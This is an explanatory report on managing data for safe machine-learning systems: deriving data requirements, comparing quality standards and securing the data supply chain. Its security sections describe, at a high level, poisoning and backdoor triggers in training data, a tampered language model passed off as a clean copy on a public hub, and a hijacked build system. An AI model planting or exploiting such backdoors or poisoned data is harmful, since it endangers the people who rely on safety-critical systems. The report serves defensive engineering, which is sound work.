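# Managing data for safe machine-learning systems: assessing its properties, designing for its faults and securing its supply chain

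## How data can make a machine-learning system unsafe

Machine learning is a way to build software by having a computer find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that almost all artificial intelligence now in use relies on it. Engineers put machine-learning components into cars, hospital equipment and factory machinery, where a wrong output can injure someone.

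Bad data can contribute to accidents in conventional systems too. The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, cites cases in which aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway, ships ran aground and patients received more radiation than planned. Conventional software keeps its logic separate from its data, so an engineer can read and check the logic. In a learned component, the logic also comes from the data.

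### Behaviour from examples

Programmers of safety-related software normally work from high-level requirements to low-level ones. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) explain that high-level requirements state what the design must do, while low-level requirements tell the coder how to do it, often in formulae or near-code. A tester can then check each piece of code against its low-level requirement. Nobody knows how to write low-level requirements for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. Banks and Ashmore suggest that if a team could specify the exact behaviour it wants, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety application.

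So the developer supplies examples instead. Each example, or sample, comes with a label, which is the answer that the model should give. The model itself is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training program runs the model on a sample, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts the weights a little so that the loss falls, and repeats this over the whole dataset, looking for weights that make the average loss small:

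average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(output for sample i, label for sample i)

Training minimizes average error, which can hide dangerous failures on rare cases. If wheelchair users at night make up one sample in 10,000, mistakes on them get one ten-thousandth of the total weight, and training can reach a low average with a model that misses every one of them. Inspecting the code will not reveal the omission. Banks and Ashmore conclude that training data takes the place of the low-level requirements, so missing data leaves the specification incomplete.

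### Four kinds of data, and an invented shuttle

A small example helps distinguish the kinds of data. The example and all its figures are invented. A low-speed passenger shuttle must detect pedestrians with a camera and a learned detector. It must work in three light conditions (day, dusk, night) and three weathers (dry, rain, fog), and detect three types of pedestrian (adult, child, wheelchair user), each either in full view or partly hidden. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, far fewer than any real street would present.

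The shuttle's developers need *training data* to set the model's weights and *validation data* to compare versions of the model and adjust settings while they work. They use *test data* to measure how the finished model performs on samples that had no part in building it. *Operational data* is whatever the camera records once the shuttle carries passengers. It arrives without labels, so the shuttle has no correct answers to check its output against and cannot count its own mistakes.

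Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) divided their data this way when they built SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents its whole safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team put about 80% of their development data into training and the rest, 27,843 images, into validation. They used the validation images to choose the score above which the model reports a pedestrian, 0.448. A result on those images would overstate the model's performance, because the team had tuned that threshold to them.

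The team kept separate data for testing. It used three of the simulator's eight human figures for development, two for the developers' own tests and three for a final test by outsiders. The only child was among the last three, so the final test checked whether a model developed without any child figures would still detect a child. The engineering firm Semcon led the development with support from the research institute RISE. Engineers from another firm, Infotiv, who had no part in building the model, led the final testing.

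*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the method that SMIRK followed, calls the outsiders' set "verification data". The related term "validation" causes confusion because it has two meanings. To a software engineer, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. In machine learning, it means frequent checks by the development team during training, as *Implementing requirements using ML* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson) points out. A manager who hears that a model "passed validation" may therefore wrongly assume that it was checked independently.

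### The path of one image

One image in the shuttle project shows a wheelchair user at dusk, in the rain, half hidden by a parked van. A collection team may have recorded it with a camera on a test vehicle, or the compilers of a public dataset may have found it on a website years earlier. In that case, the shuttle's engineers know nothing about the photographer, the camera or the street.

Data engineers might prepare the image by cropping it, rescaling its pixel values from the range 0–255 to 0–1, or making darker copies to stand in for scenes too rare or dangerous to film. An annotator, perhaps at an outside firm, then draws a box around the person and labels it "pedestrian". If nobody has decided whether the box should include the part of the person behind the van, each annotator will decide alone. IT staff store the image and label on a server, where anyone with write permission can change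 either.

Next a machine-learning engineer adds the image to the training set, chooses a type of model and a loss function, and starts the training. The image's only trace in the trained model is a slight influence on millions of weights, and nobody can recover the image by inspecting them. Testers try the model on other images. Integration engineers connect it to the shuttle's camera and brakes, and a transport operator puts the vehicle on the road.

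Data from a system in use can also feed back into its training. Ashmore and colleagues note that some applications may update their models weekly or even nightly. If those updates learn from operational data, users supply the system's training data, whether or not they mean well. NCSC gives Microsoft's Tay chatbot as an example of a poisoning attack, an attack through the data that a model learns from.

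A dozen people in several organisations may have handled the image by then. ASD (2023), security guidelines on the Australian Signals Directorate's site, describes a simple scheme in which one "provider" is responsible for everything from data curation to maintenance, but acknowledges that modern supply chains often have many actors. ASD (2025) divides the chain into training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and notes that vendors often have to source or manage these parts. According to NCSC, whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences what the model does. An annotator's mistake, which code review will not catch, can do as much damage as a faulty line of code.

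### Three routes from data to harm

**Data unsuited to the task.** A dataset can be genuine and well kept but still wrong for its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which reportedly had very high accuracy. Hospitals would use the model for both sexes, but 93.6% of its training data came from men. They warn that its results could fall far short of those promised for under-represented patients, though the example includes no documented injury.

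Such a weakness can stay hidden when the test data has the same imbalance as the training data. Suppose a model is right for 95% of men and 70% of women. On a test set that is also 93.6% male, it scores 0.936 × 95 + 0.064 × 70, or 93.4%. On a ward with equal numbers of men and women, it scores 82.5%. Ordinary software tests do not reveal the problem, because the program carries out its calculation correctly. Guidance from the University of York calls for training data that covers all operating scenarios and, separately, for performance that does not drop much between training data and test data. Meeting only the second condition does not protect a team against this weakness, since both sets can lack the same people. The shuttle's team, for example, could collect hundreds of thousands of frames over a summer without filming a wheelchair user in fog at night.

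**Someone can tamper with data or models before a developer uses them.** NCSC describes a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to produce erroneous output, then uploaded it to a public model hub disguised as a clean copy of another popular model. A developer who downloaded it would have found that the file loaded, ran and answered questions, which is all that conventional tests check.

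Alterations to training data can be harder still to catch. An attacker may insert samples that create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. For the shuttle, the trigger could be an umbrella with a certain pattern. A tester who does not know the pattern will not think to try it, and cannot test every possible input. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports NCSC's view that the inputs to a model could number in the billions, too many to verify. A camera has far more possible inputs than that. SMIRK's images measure 752 by 480 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 360,960 different images, a number more than 108,000 digits long.

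Inspecting a model's weights cannot replace testing the model, because the weights are just numbers. Comparing versions is also of limited help, because datasets and models change constantly during normal work. NCSC warns that this makes a malicious change hard to tell from a legitimate update.

A machine-learning system can be unsafe when its operational data differs from the data it was tested on, even if the training data was suitable, nobody tampered with it, and the tests were accurate. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. The predictions are highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which shift with demand and capacity. A hospital short of beds may admit only its sickest patients, and the model is then used on a different population from the one it was tested on.

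The software has not changed in such a case, and rerunning the release tests would give the same passes as before, because the tests still use data from the old patients. Engineers call this kind of change over time "drift". A sudden change can do the same harm, for example if the shuttle's operator opens a route along a harbour where the fog is thicker than any in the test set. NCSC adds that designers cannot rely on the model to notice a jump in errors, so they need another way to detect it.

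All three routes can produce the same failure. If the shuttle starts failing to detect children at dusk, the cause may be a dataset with too few examples, tampering with the data, or a new school uniform that blends into the hedges. Similarly, finding a wrong label is not enough to tell whether the annotator made a mistake or was paid to mislabel it.

### Safety and security

Safety work tries to prevent harm from unintended faults, mistakes and circumstances, while security work deals with deliberate attacks. The two overlap wherever an attack could injure someone. But the theft of a model is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt, and a kidney model trained mostly on men is a safety problem without any attacker.

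The boundary affects what a safety argument covers. Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but does not perform well enough. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks, so their SMIRK paper leaves security out. That is reasonable for a demonstrator in a simulator, but on a public street the argument that the vehicle is safe would not cover a poisoned dataset.

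Careless and deliberate errors can also be distributed differently across a dataset. Suppose that the shuttle's dataset is spread evenly over the 54 combinations and that 1% of its labels are wrong. If the errors are careless and fall at random, about 1% of the labels in each combination are wrong. An attacker could put the same number of wrong labels into one combination. Each combination holds 1/54 of the data, about 1.85%, so 54% of the labels there would be wrong. An audit of randomly chosen labels would find roughly 1% wrong in both cases.

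Both safety engineers and cyber security agencies have produced guidance. Safety engineers wrote AMLAS and the *Data Safety Guidance*, which start from hazards and examine how data could contribute to them. ISO's *Medical devices* guidance applies an existing risk-management process to medical devices that use machine learning. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for AI and ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI systems appear alongside drug-industry guidelines in CMAC's *Regulatory Use & Lifecycle Management* and *Validation & Uncertainty Quantification*. Cyber security agencies started from the attacker. NCSC published the first edition of its *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022, followed in November 2023 by guidelines that 19 international partners endorsed. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, builds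 on those. The two groups have since moved closer together. Engineers who claim conformance with the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance must now analyse what malicious data could make a system do, and NCSC observed in its first edition that checks against poisoning also help to find honest mistakes and biases.

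## Writing down what the data must be like

A data requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or be like for the system to meet a safety requirement. To derive one, engineers identify a hazard, set a safety requirement for the whole system, work out what the learned component must achieve, and then decide what its data must be like.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) follow these steps for a car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. They first ask how many misses per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance. These figures give the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera records many frames during each approach,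 so the car can miss a sign in some frames and still stop. How far away it must see the sign depends on its top speed and on its braking in bad conditions.

The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of frames when one stands within 80 metres. Two other requirements keep false detections below 1% of frames and position error within 1.2 metres. The paper explains the reasoning behind these numbers but does not show the calculation, and they can only be judged alongside the rest of the car. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, a 1% rate would allow an average of one false stop sign every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the car's decision software ignores isolated detections.

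### Six requirements for the shuttle

The hazard is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian in its path. Suppose the operator expects the shuttle to encounter someone in its path 500 times a year, and the safety team will accept one undetected person in 20 years. The safety requirement for the system is then at most one detection failure in 10,000 encounters.

The shuttle's top speed is 18 km/h, or 5 metres a second. It travels 3 metres while the computer and brakes react, needs 5 metres to stop on a wet road, and should leave a gap of 2 metres. It must therefore recognise a person by the time they are 10 metres away. (For people who step out closer than that, the team needs other safeguards, such as a lower speed near crossings.) The detector starts to look for people at 20 metres, so it has 10 metres, or two seconds, in which to find them. To avoid braking for every false alarm, the software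 waits for half a second of continuous detection. That gives the detector four separate half-second windows. If it succeeds in 90% of windows, and a miss in one window does not make a miss in the next more likely, the chance that it misses a person in all four is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. A detector that misses a half-hidden wheelchair user in the first window may well fail in the other three for the same reason, and the chance of missing the person in all four is then closer to one in ten. The team has to test how often misses persist, and raise the 90% if they do. It could instead test the one-in-10,000 figure directly, but that would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

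The learned component must then detect a person in at least 90% of half-second windows between 20 and 10 metres, in each of the 54 combinations of light, weather, pedestrian and visibility. If the requirement applied only to the average, the detector could meet it and still fail in the rare combinations. Six data requirements follow.

| Concern | Data requirement |
|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Every image comes from the shuttle's model of camera, mounted 1.8 to 2.2 metres above the road. |
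| Situations | The test data contains at least 300 encounters in each of the 54 combinations, each filmed from 20 metres down to 10. |
| Shares | Each combination makes up at least 1% of the encounters in the training data. |
| Labels | Each box encloses the whole person, including any hidden part. In each combination, a check of 200 random labels finds no more than four wrong. |
| Separation | No street appears in both the development data and the test data. |
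| Age and origin | Every image carries its date, place and camera. No test image is more than two years old. |

The number of encounters is set at 300 because that is enough to measure a 90% success rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, even if the four windows of an encounter always succeed or fail together. The label check covers each combination separately because wrong labels can cluster in one combination even when the dataset as a whole seems to have few of them.

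Unlike the requirement on situations, a requirement such as "The images shall be representative of conditions on the route" can't be checked, because nobody could describe a dataset that clearly fails it. The stop-sign example has the same weakness in its requirement that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera. Paterson and colleagues accept a different camera because its performance is "comparable". Their requirement that all road signs in the images be signs found on UK roads is much better, because it exposes a fault in the data. The images came from Germany, so the team had to search for irrelevant signs and remove them.

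A team can also meet a checkable requirement without achieving its purpose. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife warnings were scarce, so the team in the example merged them into a single class. This made the counts equal but gave the detector no more examples of each animal.

### The four properties in AMLAS

The stop-sign example follows AMLAS, the University of York's method. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data requirements under four headings, which match the first four rows of the shuttle's table.

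*Relevance* is how well the data matches the place and equipment of intended use. A requirement that sensor positions match those on the vehicle, for example, rules out aerial photographs of roads. *Completeness* is how far the data covers the conditions the system will meet, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns. *Balance* is how many samples there are of each kind. A dataset can have equal numbers of every class and still be unbalanced in another feature, such as weather or sex. *Accuracy* covers the labels and any distortion that collection or processing might introduce. If a car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators need to know which point of the body counts as the position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part nearest the roadway.

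The developers must also explain in a report why these requirements would make it possible to train a safe enough model. They then produce three datasets, one each for development, their own tests and independent verification, and log their decisions. Finally, they check the datasets against the requirements and justify any shortfall. For example, nobody can film young children running in front of fast cars, but the method allows simulated images if the team can show that the differences from reality do not matter.

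Paterson and colleagues exempt verification data from the need to be balanced and complete. It should contain disproportionately many realistic but difficult cases, because its purpose is to find where the model fails. A data requirement should therefore name the dataset it applies to, as the shuttle's requirements do.

### Asking what happens when a property is lost

The four headings suit a dataset for training and testing a model. The *Data Safety Guidance* covers all safety-related data, from design specifications to maintenance records, and its February 2026 edition lists 24 properties. The list, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club describes as non-exhaustive, includes familiar properties such as completeness, accuracy, timeliness and traceability, and less obvious ones such as sequencing (keeping data in the required order) and disposability (being able to delete it permanently).

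One property, "Goldilocks", means having neither too much data nor too little. The guidance illustrates it with several safety-critical systems that shared a data link. One transmitter failed and filled the link with random noise. The designers had meant the receivers' error checks for occasional errors. With so much noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, and the resulting behaviour was potentially lethal.

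The guidance builds on six principles:

1. Define data safety requirements that address the ways in which data contributes to hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy them.
4. Find and reduce hazards that arise from how the system uses its data.
5. Match the confidence in all this to the data's contribution to risk.
6. Keep to the principles through every change, reuse and new purpose.

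The fourth principle covers harm from data that is correct. The guidance gives the example of a ship's electronic chart that drops small features when the navigator zooms out, just when the crew needs to know about them. The shuttle has the same problem if its software shrinks each image to save computing time and a distant child becomes too blurred to recognise.

To find such hazards, a team can use guidewords, which are short prompts from an established method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team takes one property of one dataset at a time and asks what would happen if that property were lost in a particular way. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives "no", "less" and "wrong" as examples. For the shuttle, "no" might suggest a dataset without wheelchair users at night, "less" a dataset with too little fog, and "wrong" boxes that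 leave out a person's legs. The team then writes a data requirement for each answer that leads to a hazard.

The method depends on the imagination of the people using it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that in 2020 a team used the guidance's guidewords and still overlooked some failures. The system detected and rejected bad data, but nobody had asked what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

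A data safety assurance level indicates how rigorously a team must demonstrate the relevant properties of a given set of data. The team must justify each level, carry it through the design, and use checks and tools that suit it. In the shuttle project, a missing label on a child could teach the model to ignore children, so those labels would need a high level and perhaps a second annotator. Street names in the image records, where an error might be a misspelling, would need a much lower level.

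The previous edition (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) divides the work into four phases: establishing the context, identifying risks, analysing them, and evaluating and treating them. The 2026 edition keeps substantially the same process and names machine learning as a subject that needs further elaboration, a need that is evident from its list of properties.

### Where the lists agree and differ

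Two other sets of standards have their own terms for dataset properties. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. According to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), it defines quality by whether data meets an organisation's own requirements for a specific context, so an organisation with no written requirements has nothing to measure quality against. The standard separates inherent quality, which is the data's own potential to serve a task, from system-dependent quality, which is how much of that potential a given system can use. Reis and colleagues found more than 38 quality characteristics in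 the literature, with no agreed definitions. They kept the inherent ones that depend on which data a vehicle records, and arrived at four: relevance, balance, diversity and similarity.

| Concern | AMLAS | Data Safety Guidance | ISO/PAS 8800 | Reis and colleagues, using ISO/IEC 5259 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data match the place of use? | Relevance | Fidelity | Representativeness | Relevance |
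| Are any situations missing? | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | Diversity |
| Are there enough of each kind? | Balance | No direct equivalent | Partly representativeness | Balance |
| Are values and labels right? | Accuracy | Integrity, accuracy | Accuracy, correctness | Left out: selection does not affect it |
| Are training and test data separate? | A rule of the process | No direct equivalent | Independence | Not included |
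| Is the data too old? | Not a separate property | Timeliness, lifetime | Temporality | Not included |
| Can anyone trace its origin? | The data log | Traceability, history | Traceability | Not included |

All four lists cover missing situations and whether the data match the place of use. The *Data Safety Guidance* has the longest list but no property for balance or for the separation of training and test data, which matter mainly when a machine learns from the data. AMLAS has no separate heading for the age of the data. A team that used only one list could overlook a whole kind of fault, so the last two of the shuttle's requirements go beyond the four AMLAS headings.

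The same word can also mean different things. The *Data Safety Guidance* describes accurate data in its table of properties as having enough detail for its intended use, but its glossary defines accuracy as closeness to a true value. Abbaspour and colleagues look for accuracy in annotation rules, quality checks and measured label errors. Two engineers could agree that a dataset must be accurate and then check different things, so the requirement should specify what to measure.

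Balance and representativeness can conflict. If wheelchair users at night account for one in 10,000 encounters on the route, a representative sample of 100,000 encounters would have about ten of them. The shuttle's training data must have at least 1% in each combination, far more than their share on the route. The extra examples help the model learn, but a miss rate averaged over such data would not be the miss rate on the route. To estimate the rate on the route, the team would have to weight each combination's miss rate by how often the combination occurs there.

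### Training data as a requirement

Banks and Ashmore put training data in the place of the detailed requirements that programmers normally work from, so they ask of it what an aviation software standard, DO-178C, asks of those requirements. The standard wants them to be accurate, consistent, verifiable and so on. Translated to training data, this gives nine areas in which a developer needs confidence. The data must:

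- relate to the intent of the high-level requirements
- be free of bias
- be sufficient
- be correct in both form and meaning
- address normal operation and abnormal conditions
- be consistent with itself
- conform to standards
- be compatible with the computer that will run the model
- be verifiable

They illustrate the areas with a hypothetical drone that must detect whether it has landed from its acceleration, height and airspeed. For abnormal conditions, the training data should include landings in which one sensor fails, for example when the altimeter reads 100 feet while the other sensors indicate a landing. They consider it unreasonable to plan for three failures at once. Self-consistency is harder because a very smooth landing on wet ground can produce almost the same readings as flight, so two nearly identical samples may carry the labels "landing" and "in air". More data will not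 resolve this contradiction, so the drone may need another sensor.

The nine areas add failed sensors and samples that contradict each other, which the property lists do not bring out. But the comparison with requirements is limited, because a conventional requirement states a rule for every case it covers, while a sample gives the right answer for one case. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that what the model does between samples also depends on the learning algorithm and the model's structure. They argue that, for learned components, current practice can adequately satisfy only two of the five software safety principles behind the *Data Safety Guidance*: setting safety requirements for the system and matching confidence to risk. They call their list a bare minimum for any claim about the requirements of a learned system, and do not claim that it is complete.

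Written data requirements partly make up for this weakness. An assessor can read a requirement such as "at least 300 encounters in each combination" and ask whether it is enough and whether the data meets it, but cannot work out such a rule from 100,000 images.

### What published datasets and working teams can show

Many developers start from a public dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm looked for published evidence of the nine ISO/PAS 8800 properties in well-known driving datasets. They rated evidence as explicit only if a publication documented it in line with the standard's definition, and as partial if it was incomplete or nobody could audit it.

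Four datasets of real driving, KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X, had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, thanks to calibrated sensors and public evaluation tools. Of the other five properties, accuracy, completeness and representativeness had only partial evidence in all four datasets, because the publications gave no measured label error rates or coverage targets. KITTI had partial evidence of independence and none of temporality, and the reverse was true of the other three. Two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, had explicit evidence only of traceability and verifiability, since most other properties depend on what the user chooses to simulate.

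The ratings cover the datasets' documentation, so a gap does not prove that the data is bad. These datasets were built to compare research models, which depends more on a repeatable test than on coverage of a particular city. But nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore, and a shuttle team elsewhere could not tell from the nuScenes publications whether the data meets its requirements and would have to measure that itself.

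Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, report similar gaps inside companies. They interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union about data quality under EU law. The practitioners described legal principles that nobody had translated into engineering tasks, data pipelines spread across tools, and unclear boundaries between technical and legal teams. Work on data quality tended to be reactive and timed to audits. The practitioners wanted to know which steps, documents and checks would count as sufficient evidence.

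The study is a weak guide to safety engineering. Nine of the 14 participants worked in finance or auditing, those with jobs in transport worked on things like fraud prediction and staff statistics, and the researchers recruited mainly through professional networks and events. Still, the participants had a general principle and a dataset but no agreed steps for getting from one to the other, which is the problem the four-step derivation is meant to solve.

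### When is data sufficient?

The practitioners' question raises an obvious objection to the guidance. AMLAS bases its argument on the claim that the data is "sufficient", and Banks and Ashmore include sufficiency among their nine areas, but neither gives a number. A developer could collect whatever data is convenient and call it sufficient, and an assessor would have no figure to check that claim against.

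Putting numbers in a requirement is not enough to resolve the objection. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example that requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Anyone can check whether a dataset meets this requirement, and in their example a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. But 10,000 annotated images of empty roads at noon would pass. They say reviewers should confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating conditions, but they do not show how.

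The stop-sign example has a similar gap. Paterson and colleagues turn their three safety requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins and colleagues had warned in the 2021 guidance that a model can do well on a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues require the developer to show that 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements, but their example omits the proof.

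The best reply to the objection is that no general number can exist, because the threshold has to come from the hazard. Suppose the shuttle's operator doubles its top speed to 36 km/h. The shuttle now needs 20 metres to brake instead of 5, and 28 metres in all with the reaction time and the gap. To keep its four half-second windows, the detector must start finding people at 48 metres instead of 20. At that distance a person appears less than half as tall in the image. The old dataset has no images of people that far away, so it is no longer sufficient, although its contents have not changed. A standard with one number for all shuttles would not account for this difference in speed.

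Somebody has to choose the limit on acceptable risk for the hazard itself. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for this limit: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users. The shuttle's limit of one miss in 20 years is one such choice. People can dispute it, but they can see it and trace its effect on the number of images.

This reply works better for test data than for training data. The shuttle team can calculate how many encounters it needs to measure a 90% success rate, but nobody can calculate in advance how many images will teach a model to reach that rate. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, and claim only that good data makes one possible. In practice, developers train a model, test it and collect more data for the cases where it fails. The 1% minimum share in the shuttle's training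 data is therefore a reasoned starting point, and the team should expect to revise it.

If the missing data is too rare or expensive to collect, the team can change how the system is used. Banks and Ashmore suggest restricting where their drone may fly until its developers have data for the missing conditions. The shuttle's operator could likewise keep it in the depot on foggy nights until the test data includes the required 300 encounters with wheelchair users in night fog, both in full view and partly hidden, and the detector has passed its tests on them.

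## Taking in data and recording where it came from

The shuttle's team could lift the ban on driving on foggy nights sooner by buying images instead of waiting for fog. Suppose it orders 12,000 training images of wheelchair users in night fog from a film company that uses the same model of camera. The team then has to decide whether to add the company's files to its training data. It also needs records that will still be useful in five years if somebody finds a fault in them.

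Official advice on securing the data supply chain is recent. ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from a European standards body, found no legal, policy or standards framework written specifically for the subject. Government agencies have since published two guides. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) followed in October and covers the whole supply chain. Agencies from eight countries signed a revision of the Australian guide in March 2026, and its New Zealand edition is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

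The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining and testing outside data, testing model performance, assessing supply chain integrity and revising risk management. Beyond the changes in the summary, the revision also advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, keep a registry of approved model versions and carry out due diligence on vendors. The original cited research in which around 25% of organisations had suffered data poisoning, but the revision more cautiously gives the number as "several".

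Neither NSA's document nor the revised guidance sets out intake as a numbered procedure, but their advice fits into six steps:

1. Choose a source and agree terms with the supplier.
2. Quarantine the delivery on an isolated system.
3. Scan it for malicious content and test it against the data requirements.
4. Record where it came from and what anyone has done to it.
5. Fix the version, so that any later change to a file will show.
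6. Release it for use, on the decision of a named person.

### Choosing a supplier

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", an idea borrowed from the checks that banks make on their customers. The buyer finds out who owns the supplier, whether a hostile party could put pressure on it, and how it protects its data. The shuttle's team would ask who can change files on the film company's server and whether the company sends its labelling to a subcontractor. The answers can go out of date because, as NCSC-NZ notes, a supplier's ownership and control may change.

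The NSA urges buyers to consider asking for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This is a weak assurance, because a supplier that has checked nothing knows of no compromised data and can sign honestly. The shuttle's team should ask for the better standard described in the same document, in which suppliers state how they filtered their data and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering worked.

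Contracts can turn such requests into duties. NCSC-NZ suggests audit rights, continuity requirements, limits on a supplier's use of the customer's data for training, and a clear division of responsibilities. It also wants suppliers to report incidents on discovery. For the shuttle, the contract could require:

- a signed list of hashes with every delivery
- the instructions that the labellers followed, and the names of any subcontractors
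- storage of the unprocessed originals for as long as the shuttles run
- a warning within 24 hours if the company finds that someone has altered the data

The warning may be the most valuable of these, because the shuttle's team might be unable to detect an alteration made at the film company.

Datasets that a program has gathered from across the web have no supplier to sign a contract and no curator who would notice a malicious edit. NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data themselves not to use it for now. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented model or component to justify the choice and record the risks, according to AI News.

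### Quarantine and testing

Delivered data should first go to a dedicated, isolated system, where automated tests check it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. NCSC-NZ says that organisations should move the data to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security". For the shuttle, the isolated system could be a computer with no stored passwords and no connection to the training servers. Isolation matters because an attacker can craft an image file to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, so even opening a delivered image carries some risk.

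The team first compares the files with the supplier's signed list and scans them for malware. It then opens every image and checks its date, place and camera. The NSA treats missing metadata of this kind as a risk in itself, because nobody can interpret the data properly without it. The team also checks 200 randomly chosen labels and rejects the batch if more than four are wrong, as specified in its data requirements.

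A search for duplicates should include near-duplicates. If the film company had shot 3,000 images and delivered each at four slightly different brightness levels, the team would have received the right number of files, all different, but only a quarter of the variety it paid for.

The agencies do not define their base level of security, so each organisation has to set its own minimum standard. Even a strict standard has limits because, as Sherman points out, integrity controls on data collected from the internet detect changes made after collection, but not data that was already bad when somebody uploaded it. NSA says that suspicious data should not be stored. The team can still keep the hashes of rejected files and the reasons for rejecting them, so that it can recognise the same files if another seller offers them.

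### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. If one pixel in an image file changes, about half of the hash's bits change. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one. A computer that tried a billion billion files a second for a billion years would have a chance of about 3 in 10 to the power of 43 of finding one.

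The film company hashes each image and label file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest. The manifest's hash identifies that version of the dataset. If the hash does not match on arrival, the team can compare the two manifests line by line to find the files that differ. If the team later corrects even a single label, it makes a new manifest and gives the dataset a new version number.

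Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of links to images on other people's websites, because the content behind a link can change after the dataset is published. NSA advises curators of such datasets to attach a hash to every item, and downloaders to discard any item that doesn't match its hash.

A hash on its own gives little protection if it sits on the same server as the data, where an intruder can replace both. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The film company keeps a private key secret and gives its customers a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the manifest's hash and the private key, and the team's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. An intruder without the private key can alter the manifest but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version.

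The team must also be sure that the public key belongs to the film company. NSA therefore encourages using certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys. It also recommends signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer. A shuttle may stay in service for 15 years, and its records must remain trustworthy for at least that long.

A matching hash shows only that the team's copy is identical to the published file. It does not detect changes made before publication, as NCSC-NZ warns. If an employee of the film company shifted the boxes on half the wheelchair users before the company made its manifest, every hash would still match. The signature would add only that someone with the company's key had vouched for those files. That person may never have looked at them, or may have stolen the key.

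An attacker may not need to steal a signing key. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. The attackers got into its automated build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys. The paper explains that a legitimate build system can still produce valid signatures when an attacker controls it.

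A sceptic can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the hashes. NCSC-NZ suggests something similar for models, in which developers release the components with build instructions and users assemble the model and verify it with a checksum. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this cannot work for training, because the order in which processors finish their calculations varies and small rounding differences build up over millions of steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights. Comparing hashes can therefore confirm that someone packaged a model correctly, but a mismatch after retraining is not evidence of tampering.

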